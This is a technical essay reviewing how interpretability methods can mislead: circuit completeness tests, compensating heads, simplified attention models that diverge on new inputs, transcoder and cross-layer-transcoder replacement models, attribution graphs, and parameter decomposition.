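The completeness criterion applies to every subset of a circuit's heads, and a circuit with n heads has 2ⁿ subsets. The IOI circuit has 26 heads and therefore about 67 million subsets, which would take about two years to test at one second each. At the same rate, a circuit with 40 heads would take about 35,000 years.

Checking only pairs takes much less computation, since 26 heads form 325 pairs. But if any one of three heads can do a job alone, removing two of them changes nothing, so checking pairs misses the redundancy. Random sampling can miss such combinations too. In the IOI study, random sampling made the full circuit look much better than the naive one, while greedy search revealed similarly large gaps in both. Passing the test on sampled subsets is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is complete.

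Redundancy also makes the result of a circuit search depend on small details. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using texts that differed in how common their tokens were. Circuits from the same model had different connections but were largely interchangeable. The researchers attribute this partly to redundant or compensating pathways, which allow a search to drop one connection as long as another remains.

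### Did the model learn to compensate?

It is odd that models can compensate for ablated heads, since nobody ablates heads in normal use. McGrath et al. speculate that training may occasionally break components, which would make robustness useful, but they have no direct evidence for this.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can do the same job, and that each does it only if the residual stream indicates that the job still needs doing. In support of this, they found that the Backup Name Movers sometimes copy names in ordinary text without any ablation. These heads also start copying names in the IOI task when given the stream that the Name Movers normally read. However, their informal impression is that other heads don't compensate for the loss of induction heads or previous-token heads, so this can't be how every head works.

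Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the apparent backup was already opposing the ablated component, and that ablation merely releases this opposition. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judge statements true or false. In each, they varied the signal in one or two neurons that carry much of the verdict. A signal strength λ of 1 is normal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 inserts the value from the opposite statement. They model the contribution of a later unit as

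E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" and γ are constants. If own is 1 and γ is −3, the unit contributes −2 in the intact model and +1 when λ is 0. An ablation that compared only these two points would suggest that a backup had switched on, although the unit responds in the same way throughout. A true switch would stay at −2 until the signal fell below some threshold.

Lines fitted to the contributions at three signal strengths predicted those at two others fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model. Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A switch could also produce a nonzero slope, so the predictions are better evidence against a switch than the slopes are. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten testable heads fitted the pattern, and all seven had negative slopes.

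These results favour steady opposition over emergency backup on two tasks. But training may still have favoured the opposition for another reason, such as correcting an overshoot. Gupta and colleagues found that in their smaller models the preference for the right name rises above its final value in the middle layers and then falls.

The intervention can also exaggerate the response. If a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart, the midpoint is 3, and setting the activation to 0 corresponds to a λ of −3, compared with −1 for the false statement. The intervention therefore inserts a signal for the wrong answer three times as strong as the false statement's own, rather than removing the signal.

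*Joint ablation* can show that one component compensates for another. In the first example, ablating A alone reduces performance by 0.6 and ablating B alone reduces it by 0.2, but ablating both reduces it by 1.6. The extra 0.8 is how much more B contributes when A is missing. Joint ablation can't show whether B learned to act as a backup or simply responded to a changed input, because the result would be the same either way.

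Freezing later components helps locate the compensation. When Gupta and colleagues ablated heads with a combined direct effect of 0.80 logits in the smallest Pythia model, the logit difference rose by 0.07. It fell by 0.08 when they also froze the main backup heads, and by 0.73 when they froze the opposing heads as well. Most of the compensation therefore depended on the opposing heads. Freezing layer normalisation similarly separates rescaling from changes in the components. But a frozen opposing head keeps suppressing an answer that the ablated heads no longer promote, and this combination may never occur on a real input.

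Showing that a compensating component has a learned role requires evidence from the unmodified model, such as ordinary text on which the component performs the same function. This evidence exists for the Backup Name Movers, so they are probably ordinary parts of GPT-2 small that the model rarely uses to copy the right name in the IOI sentences.

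## Simplified models that match on familiar inputs and diverge on new ones

Researchers alter networks to test explanations of them, as in ablation and patching, and also to make the networks readable. Nobody can identify an algorithm by looking at a few thousand vectors of 32 or 768 numbers, so researchers reduce the vectors to something they can plot or sort, then describe the result.

### Reading an attention head

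Attention heads are a common target, because their weights show which tokens they take information from. A head multiplies the residual stream at the current position by one matrix to get a *query*, q, and the stream at each token so far by another matrix to get that token's *key*, k. The weight that position i gives to token j is

weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ),

where m runs over all the tokens up to i. Explaining the head's attention therefore means explaining what the keys and queries encode.

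Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested three ways to simplify this:

- *Low-rank projection* uses singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the direction that accounts for most of the variation in a set of vectors, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the rest, and so on. The analyst keeps the first few directions of the keys and queries and drops the others.
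- *Clustering* groups similar vectors and replaces each key and query with the centre of its group.
- *One-hot attention* leaves the keys and queries alone, but gives the highest-scoring token a weight of 1 and every other token a weight of 0.

An analyst who describes a plot of the first two or three directions is in effect describing a network that has only those directions. The description explains the original network only if the two networks behave alike, including on untested inputs.

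A simplified model can diverge from the original network on new inputs even when it matches the network exactly on the analyst's sample. Suppose an activation records two features, a and b, as the vector (3a, b). Each feature is +1 or −1, and a later layer outputs "yes" if the second number is positive and "no" otherwise. If a and b always agree in the sample, every activation is (3, 1) or (−3, −1). These points lie on one line through the origin, so a simplified model that projects activations onto that line reproduces them exactly. But a new input with a = 1 and b = −1 has the activation (3, −1), which the projection changes to (2.4, 0.8). The second number is now positive, so the simplified model outputs "yes" where the original outputs "no".

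### A network that matches brackets

Friedman and colleagues tested whether this happens in trained networks by building the simplified networks and running them. They used Dyck-(20,10), a language of correctly nested brackets with 20 bracket types and at most 10 levels of nesting. For example, "([])" is correctly nested, but "([)]" isn't. The network reads a string from left to right and predicts the next bracket. They scored its predictions of closing brackets that come at least 10 positions after their opening brackets.

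Yao and colleagues published a hand-written transformer for such languages in 2021. Its first layer counts each opening bracket as +1 and each closing one as −1, then averages these values with equal weight to get the nesting depth divided by the position. In "( [ ] { }" the depths are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, so the first layer's average at the last bracket is 1/5. The second layer finds the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. Here that is "(", so the next closing bracket has to be ")".

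Friedman's group trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 sentences, with one attention head per layer and 32-dimensional keys and queries. The simplified views suggested that these networks had learned something close to Yao's solution. In the SVD plots of the second layer's head, a vector's direction depended on depth and its length depended on position. In the clustering, most queries had the same depth as the nearest cluster of keys.

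The researchers then compared the original and simplified networks on test sets of 20,000 sentences each. They measured how often the two networks predicted the same bracket and how much their attention weights differed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if the weights are identical. A sentence's *structure* is its pattern of opening and closing brackets, ignoring their types, so "([])[]" and "{()}()" have the same structure.

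| Test set | Original network's accuracy | Low-rank version | One-hot version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structures seen in training, new bracket types | Perfect | Nearly 100% the same predictions with four dimensions | Close match |
| Unseen structures, up to 32 tokens | Nearly perfect | Diverges | Close match |
| Unseen structures, over 32 tokens | Nearly perfect | Diverges | Close match |
| Nesting deeper than in training | About 75% | Diverges | Slightly more accurate than the original |

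Clustering, like low-rank projection, underestimates how well the original network handles new sentences, so someone relying on either would predict failures that don't happen. One-hot attention overestimates how well the network handles deep nesting, so someone relying on it would miss failures there.

One-hot attention does better because the original model often gives the right bracket the highest weight even at unfamiliar depths, but gives too much weight to others. Suppose the right bracket is "(" with a weight of 0.4, and two instances of "[" have weights of 0.3 each. The one-hot version copies only "(". The original passes on a mixture with more "[" than "(", and may predict "]". An analyst who correctly identified the token with the highest weight but ignored the other weights could therefore be wrong about the model's answer.

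### How unfamiliar were the new sentences?

The test set of seen structures is much easier than it sounds, because structures rarely repeat except in short sentences. The longest sentence in this set had 30 tokens. Sixteen pairs of brackets can nest in over 35 million ways if depth is unlimited, so almost any new sentence from the training distribution has a structure that the network has never seen. Friedman and colleagues report in an appendix that results on a new sample from the training distribution were nearly identical to those for long unseen structures.

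The finding is worse for low-rank projection than the phrase "out of distribution" suggests, because the simplified network diverged even on new sentences of the same kind as the 1,000 training sentences used to compute the SVD. An ordinary random test set would therefore have exposed the problem, and the near-100% agreement comes from an unusually easy test set.

### What the discarded directions carry

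The third SVD direction encodes whether the depth is odd or even. This is useful because every bracket changes the depth by one, so two positions at the same depth are always an even number of steps apart. This rules out half the candidates, but it doesn't distinguish depth 4 from depth 6. It may leave only one candidate in a short sentence, but it can leave many in a longer one.

The errors fit this account. On short sentences with unseen structures, the simplified networks tended to attend to a token an even number of positions too early. They had kept the odd–even distinction but lost some of the finer information about depth.

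On deeper nesting, a simplified version with eight dimensions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original network often succeeded. When the original made mistakes at shallower depths, it attended to brackets two levels too high or too low, and the simplified version made similar mistakes. Their errors differed beyond depth 10, so the simplified version could help explain some of the original's failures at familiar depths but not at new ones.

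Friedman and colleagues suggest that the original network may use extra directions to represent more deeply nested brackets, which an SVD computed on shallower sentences could discard. If so, including deeper sentences when computing the SVD might reduce the divergence. But this can't fully explain the divergence, since it also occurred on sentences like those used to compute the SVD.

A feature may matter to a network's computation while accounting for little of the variation in its activations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to classify inputs by an easy feature and a hard one. It learned both perfectly, and its last layer used them in the same way. In the activations just before that layer, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. In a demonstration in *Learned feature representations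 are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), researchers simplified a network by keeping only some of the principal components (the directions of greatest variance). Two components were enough for perfect accuracy on the easy feature, but accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

Part of the imbalance arises because networks tend to learn easy features first. The difference in variance shrank when the network was trained on the hard feature first. So a plot that captures 90% of the variance doesn't necessarily capture 90% of the computation.

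### Predicting computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the low-rank test on a more practical task. They trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in about 200,000 Java functions, then simplified one attention head at a time. They counted how often the simplified version agreed with the original on characters that the original predicted correctly.

Agreement was higher on new Java functions than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, and the difference was statistically significant for every number of dimensions they tried. It varied with the type of character:

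- For whitespace and keywords the difference was small, perhaps because nearby text is enough to predict them.
- For closing brackets it was larger, as one would expect from the Dyck results.
- For words that had appeared earlier in the function, one head stood out. Reducing its keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16 left agreement at 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages.

That head seems to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and helps copy what followed it. The simplification was already poor on Java, so a careful analyst would have rejected it before trying another language. The example therefore supports the claim that precise copying needs many dimensions better than it supports the claim that a good match can mislead.

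Java functions with deeper nesting showed no visible gap. Friedman and colleagues suggest that other clues in code written by people help predict the type of the next bracket.

A third experiment, in which transformers translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, also found problems with only some kinds of new input. The simplified models held up on new combinations with the verb "jump", which the transformers had seen only on its own, but did slightly worse on longer sequences. Earlier work had found that networks which generalise well to "jump" represent it much like the other verbs. A simplification based on familiar activations can work on a new input that produces similar activations.

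### Attention patterns that show nothing

The second head in Friedman's Dyck networks had a readable attention pattern, but *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proved that a transformer can solve Dyck without readable attention patterns.

Suppose the first layer works out each bracket's type and depth, and the second gives every token the same weight. An opening bracket contributes a vector b that is specific to its type and nesting level, and the matching closing bracket contributes −b. After "( [ ]", the sum is

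b(round, level 1) + b(square, level 2) − b(square, level 2) = b(round, level 1).

Only the unmatched opening brackets remain, and the next MLP can pick out the deepest one. The attention weights are equal on every sentence, so plotting them gives no information about the brackets. Networks that Wen and colleagues trained with attention fixed this way exceeded 99% accuracy.

The cancellation is necessary as well. Wen and colleagues consider two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only type and depth. Let u be the combined contribution of a matched pair to the second layer's attention output, and v the contribution of everything else. If someone inserts β copies of the pair into the sentence, the output after normalisation is

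(v + βu) / ‖v + βu‖.

Unless u is zero, this approaches u/‖u‖ as β grows. The information about which bracket is still open is in v, so that information is lost. Under some technical conditions, a network that is right at every length must therefore have u = 0. Wen and colleagues call this the *balance condition*. It restricts how a pair's attention scores relate to each other but leaves the overall attention pattern largely unconstrained. They also prove an approximate version for networks trained on sentences of limited length.

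Unreadable solutions provably exist, so Wen and colleagues tested whether training finds them. They trained two-layer transformers on a smaller bracket language from 40 random starting points. All of them reached at least 97% accuracy, but most did not attend mainly to the last unmatched bracket. On one test string, the average squared difference between two networks' attention patterns was 2.20 or 2.27, depending on whether the network received position information, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns. It fell to 0.24 when the researchers fixed the first layer to output only bracket type and depth, so the variation depends heavily on how much freedom the training leaves.

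Readable attention patterns can also be misleading. In networks trained to copy a string of brackets, some heads attended only to closing brackets, which doesn't help copy the other tokens. The task doesn't require attention at all, because the residual stream can carry each token to the output.

There is better evidence that the readable pattern matters in Friedman's networks. Keeping only the token with the highest weight barely changed the predictions on three of the four test sets, whereas the same change would ruin the predictions of a network that relies on equal weights. Wen and colleagues object to reading one component in isolation, but they don't claim that circuit explanations are impossible. They prove a similar result for weight matrices, showing that two networks that compute different functions can share any single matrix. They construct both networks by deleting weights from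 a larger random network, so the proof doesn't show how often this happens in trained networks.

### Predicting new behaviour from familiar data

An internal pattern can sometimes predict how a network will treat new inputs even if the pattern doesn't cause that behaviour. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of a single bracket type. The training strings fitted two rules equally well, one requiring a valid string to have as many closing brackets as opening ones and the other requiring its brackets to be properly nested. The rules disagree on the string "())(", which has matching counts but incorrect nesting.

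Some networks counted brackets and others checked nesting. A few followed neither rule on the new strings and accepted any string that started with an opening bracket. Nobody could have detected this from their answers to familiar strings, which were almost all correct. Li and colleagues suspect that the behavior is left over from early in training and that the networks suppress it on familiar strings.

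On familiar strings, some heads distinguished the positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones. Networks with such a head usually applied the nesting rule to new strings. But when the researchers made the attention in these networks uniform, those with the most common type of head followed the nesting rule *more* closely, so that type of head had been interfering with the rule.

Across all the networks, making attention uniform reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new ones. The two effects had a correlation of 0.24. An ablation that barely changes accuracy on familiar data is therefore weak evidence that a component doesn't matter. The successful predictions relied on comparing hundreds of networks trained on the same task, which isn't possible for someone trying to explain one large language model.

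### Pretrained language models

Friedman and colleagues studied small networks and simplified one component at a time. They expect that simplifying a whole circuit could cause larger divergences, and the same concern applies to models trained to replace entire layers. The likely cause, an imbalance between features, isn't limited to bracket networks, since Lampinen and colleagues report similar imbalances in transformers and image networks. These experiments don't show how much such imbalances distort a low-rank approximation of a large language model.

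Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested a related assumption on GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Circuits are also reduced versions of a network, and researchers usually find and score each one on a single dataset. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks, for instance by adding a third name to the IOI sentences or changing active sentences to passive. They extracted a circuit for each variant and ran it on the others.

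| Task | Pairs of variants | Both circuits transfer | Only one does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

A circuit extracted from Qwen2.5-7B using questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness score of 0.93 on those questions, where 1 would match the full model. It scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

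The totals mostly reflect the box task, which accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs. A circuit counts as failing to transfer whenever its score falls short by more than sampling noise, so some of the failures may be small. Still, only 3 of the 21 pairs on the well-studied IOI task transferred in both directions.

These failures may have a different cause from those in the bracket networks, where the low-rank version kept the right head but lost detail necessary for the head's computation. Rai and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that a model uses partly different mechanisms for different versions of a task. If so, describing the first circuit in more detail wouldn't help, because it lacks components that handle the other version.

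## Replacement models that reach the same output by another route

Low-rank projection makes a network readable by discarding part of it. Researchers can also build a *replacement model* by training a more readable component to imitate part of a network and substituting it for that part. They then trace the circuit in the replacement model and attribute it to the original, which is justified only if the two work in the same way.

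### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features. A *transcoder* has the same design, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, Olah (2025) admits that he underestimated this change at first. While an autoencoder only has to describe what the activations contain, a transcoder is a claim about how the layer computes its output, and it can predict that output accurately while computing it differently.

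In a *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT), each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define it by

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a^1 + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ.

Here x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a^ℓ lists the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ^ℓ is the prediction of the MLP's real output y^ℓ. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training minimises

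Σ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖w_i‖ · a_i),

where the first sum runs over layers and the second over all features. The vector w_i joins all of feature i's output vectors end to end, and λ and c are constants that the researcher sets. The first term penalises inaccurate predictions. The second is the sparsity penalty. Since tanh levels off at 1, this term roughly counts the active features.

Anthropic's largest CLT for an 18-layer research model has 10 million features, of which an average of 88 are active per token. Its largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active per token.

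### Reading an attribution graph

An *attribution graph* shows how features combine to produce one output on one prompt. To build it, the researchers run the original model and freeze its attention weights and layer-normalisation factors at the values they took. Each feature's input, before the threshold, is then a weighted sum of contributions from earlier in the network. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

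A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t),

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) is how much the target's input rises per unit of that activation, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. If a_s is 4 and w(s→t) is 0.5, the source contributes 2 to the target's input.

Besides active features, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the candidate outputs and errors. An *error node* represents the difference between an MLP's real output and the CLT's prediction. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so analysts can't trace it back to earlier nodes. The full graph can have millions of edges, so an algorithm removes the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output, and analysts group similar features by hand.

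Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". In their attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut to the answer.

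### How much of the model the graphs capture

When the largest CLT for the 18-layer model replaced every MLP, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. Errors accumulate because each layer of the replacement model receives slightly wrong activations from the one before. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found a similar pattern in an image model, which performed close to normal when its late MLPs were replaced but worse when all its MLPs were replaced on all parts of the image.

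The graphs describe the *local replacement model*, a corrected version that includes the error nodes and uses the original model's attention weights. Its output on the prompt matches the original's exactly, but only because the error nodes add whatever the features miss, so the match is not evidence that the graph is faithful.

A better measure is the share of influence on the output that comes from error nodes. On one example prompt, 61% of the influence in the CLT's graph traced back to the prompt's tokens, compared with 37% for ordinary transcoders trained on each layer separately, and the rest came from error nodes. On a malware request written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show why the model refused.

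Because attention is frozen, the graphs also don't show why the model attends to one word rather than another. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the interesting step, in which an induction head would attend to that word because it follows "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph similarly shows the model copying the letter B but not how it identified 1945 as correct. Later in 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues) introduced a way to add explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

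Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even their successful case studies capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### A transcoder that memorises an input

A transcoder with no prediction error on its training data could still be unfaithful. Olah demonstrates the problem on a one-layer network that returns the absolute value of each number in a list:

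y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i).

ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, so the network handles each number separately. Each number in the training inputs is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these inputs easily learns the right features, two for each position in the list.

Olah then made 5% of the inputs identical, using p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder learned an additional feature that contributes

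p · ReLU(k p · x − b),

where k and b are learned constants. This "datapoint feature" activates on p and outputs p. The features for the first three positions also changed so that they no longer activated on p. The original network has nothing specific to p, so the transcoder has memorised something that the network didn't.

The sparsity penalty favours the datapoint feature because it handles p, a common input, with one active feature, while the correct solution needs three. Datapoint features formed only when the data contained a repeated input and the training penalised active features, and they depended on the product of the repetition and the penalty.

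A hand-built version shows the cost on other inputs. Suppose the feature for the first position becomes ReLU(x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃), with matching changes for the second and third, and the datapoint feature's activation is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2). With the remaining positions at zero, the outputs are:

| First three inputs | Original's output | Transcoder's output | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|
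| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0) | 2 |

If the training data rarely contains inputs like the last one, training does little to correct the error.

Olah's proposed remedy uses the *Jacobian*, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. If the first number in p rises from 1 to 1.01, only the first output of the original changes. In the hand-built transcoder, all three outputs rise to 1.01. Olah therefore adds a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians,

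‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²,

and estimates it cheaply by comparing how the two respond to small changes in random directions. In the toy model this removed the datapoint feature, although some of the other features remained slightly off.

A transcoder could satisfy the Jacobian-matching penalty with features that have large weights but are barely active, so that they affect the Jacobian and little else. An exact match may also be undesirable, because if a network spreads one concept over ten neurons that also represent other concepts, its Jacobian will contain side effects that an explanation should leave out.

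Olah calls the note very preliminary and asks readers to put low confidence in all of its claims. It shows that this failure can happen but doesn't measure how often it happens in language models. Language models probably memorise some text, so a datapoint feature in a real transcoder could be faithful.

### Features that skip steps

Olah gives one reason to expect that a replacement model's computation will diverge only to a limited extent from the original model's. An ordinary transcoder replaces a single layer and has to match the true activations after each step. By analogy, two sorting programs that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same program.

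This constraint is weaker for a CLT. A CLT also has to match every layer's output, but a feature computed in layer 1 can contribute directly to layer 10's output, regardless of what the original model computed in the layers between them.

Suppose one layer of a model turns "Dallas" into "Texas", and a later layer turns "Texas" into "Austin". A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can represent this with a Dallas feature and a Texas feature. It can also use a single Dallas feature that writes "Texas" to the first layer's output and "Austin" to the later layer's output. Both versions reproduce the two layers' outputs exactly, but the single-feature version leaves out the step from Texas to Austin.

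The sparsity penalty is lower for the second version. If every output vector has length 1 and c · a_i = 1, the penalty for two features is 2 tanh(1), or about 1.52. The single feature's joined output vector has length √2, so its penalty is tanh(√2), or about 0.89. The single-feature version needs another feature for Houston and another for every other Texan city, but inactive features add nothing to the penalty. The limited size of the dictionary favours the two-feature version, because one Texas feature could serve all the cities.

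Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible case in a trained CLT. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the ordinary transcoders' graph contains a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the CLT merges into features in layer 1. Merging repeated features makes a graph easier to read, but the CLT's graph also leaves out an interaction found in the ordinary transcoders' graph, where Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature and the two kinds then reinforce each other. Ameisen and colleagues say that the CLT is unfaithful to the extent that this interaction also occurs in the original model. Comparing two replacement models can't establish whether it does. CLTs do keep some intermediate steps, such as Texas in the graph for the Dallas prompt.

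### Tests on open models

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) report the most detailed test of publicly available transcoders. One of them works at Anthropic and the other was a fellow there, so the test isn't entirely independent. They examined 13 ordinary transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and measured how closely each transcoder's Jacobian matched the original MLP's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

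For Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobian match was about 0.3. *Neuron features*, which closely copy individual neurons in the original MLP, scored about 0.3 on their own, while all the other features together scored about 0.05. The result is hard to interpret on its own because Olah expects even a good transcoder to fall short of a perfect match, and Jacobians only describe responses to small changes.

Further evidence suggests that many of the remaining features are arbitrary. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 of them had a close counterpart in the other transcoder, and roughly half of those were neuron features. In one type of transcoder, the other features stayed fairly close to their random starting values.

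They then built a replacement model from the original neurons, keeping only the most active ones and training a linear correction to their combined output. This model predicted the MLPs' outputs less accurately than transcoders did, but its final predictions were closer to the original model's than those made using transcoders. So some of what transcoders learn improves the reconstruction of MLP outputs without helping to reproduce the model's behaviour.

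Transcoders had features for specific two-word phrases, but almost no single neuron matched such a phrase. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents these phrases with dedicated features. The readability of the transcoder features doesn't show that it does, because plausible features turn up even in untrained networks.

Ablation supported some transcoder findings. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the contributions of neuron features involved in arithmetic reduced addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

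There is much less evidence on CLTs. In two small CLTs, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But CLTs are designed to find features that represent something several layers compute together, and such features wouldn't resemble a single neuron even if the connections were faithful.

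### What a successful intervention confirms

Anthropic's researchers treat the graphs as hypotheses and test them by intervening on the original model. These tests are the main defence of the method, and many of them succeed.

In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before they intervened. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features that promote naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals instead of Austin. The researchers also replaced the Texas features with California features found using a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

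Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs more systematically by ablating every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They also made the same changes to the original model and the local replacement model. The effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but they diverged further in subsequent layers, especially in size. The largest CLTs seemed to do slightly worse on this test, although they reconstructed the activations better.

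Some of these confirmations are almost guaranteed. Suppose the graph has a direct edge from feature A to feature B. The researchers weaken A by changing what it writes to the residual stream, then measure B by reading from that stream, with attention frozen. This largely repeats the calculation that produced the edge. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the real test is whether the change in B then affects feature C and the output as predicted. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to effects on the model's output.

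A graph can skip one of the model's steps and still predict the output correctly. If the graph shows A activating C directly, but the model goes from A to B to C, weakening A reduces C in both. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to change A while holding B fixed, or change B itself. The swap from Texas to California changes B, the state, so it is good evidence that the model can use the state to find the capital. It doesn't show how much of the ordinary answer depends on that step and how much on the shortcut.

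Stronger interventions are more likely to activate a hidden pathway. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values to change the output, and they usually reported the layer where the intervention had the largest effect. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, so the intervention has to be stronger to make up for the rest.

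Even if removing a set of components harms a model more than removing random ones, that doesn't show that the components carry the information needed for the answer. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, for a task with two-option questions about capital cities. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The effect also held on new questions. But giving the 12 neurons their values from questions about other countries changed almost nothing, because their activations were nearly the same on every question. The answer depended on the neurons, but there was no sign that they carried information about a particular capital.

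In a second experiment, Yavuz used two-step riddles, such as one that goes from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Copying 12 neurons' activations from the question about the first step usually made three small models give that step's answer, such as "Simba" instead of "Scar". As a control, activations copied from an unrelated riddle also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect was general disruption. Yavuz studied neurons rather than transcoder features, but the same control would help with attribution graphs.

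### Explaining the weights directly

*Parameter decomposition* is meant to avoid these problems by splitting up the network's own weights instead of training a substitute. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, which took a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) made the method more practical in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, but still worked with small models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a new version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

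The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes each piece of the weights as reading how much of its input lies along a direction v and writing that amount along a direction u. Training pushes the pieces to add up to the original weights, to be simple, and to be needed as rarely as possible. It also requires that removing any combination of unneeded pieces preserve the output. The method checks this by searching for the combination that changes the output most, whereas the previous version tried random combinations.

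The last requirement does much to exclude invented mechanisms like Olah's datapoint feature. Requiring the pieces to add up to the original weights wouldn't be enough, because one piece could add such a mechanism and another could subtract it. But removing only one of the two would then change the output, so the method would have to count both as needed.

Bushnaq and colleagues report a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders trained in the standard way. They also used the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. These are the developers' own results on a model about half the size of GPT-2 small, and it isn't known whether the method works on much larger ones. Nobody can check every combination of pieces, so the search for the most damaging removal can miss failures. The method also assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on any given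 input. The developers concede that one can call the pieces a network's true mechanisms only if one accepts that such mechanisms exist outside toy models.

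## Circuit searches and scores that favour the wrong circuit

Most automated circuit searches try many subgraphs and keep one that still scores well when everything else is ablated. They look for the removal that changes the output least, whereas parameter decomposition checks its pieces by looking for the removal that changes it most. A subgraph can score well because it contains the model's mechanism, or because ablating the rest happens to make up for what is missing, and the score alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

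### How the searches work

The searches usually treat the network as a graph of heads and MLP layers. An *edge* carries one component's output to one later component. Removing an edge means that this later component receives a replacement value while all the others still receive the original. Many searches compare the circuit's output with the model's using the *KL divergence*,

KL = Σ p_model(t) · log(p_model(t) / p_circuit(t)),

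where the sum runs over all tokens t. It is zero if the circuit and the model give every token the same probability.

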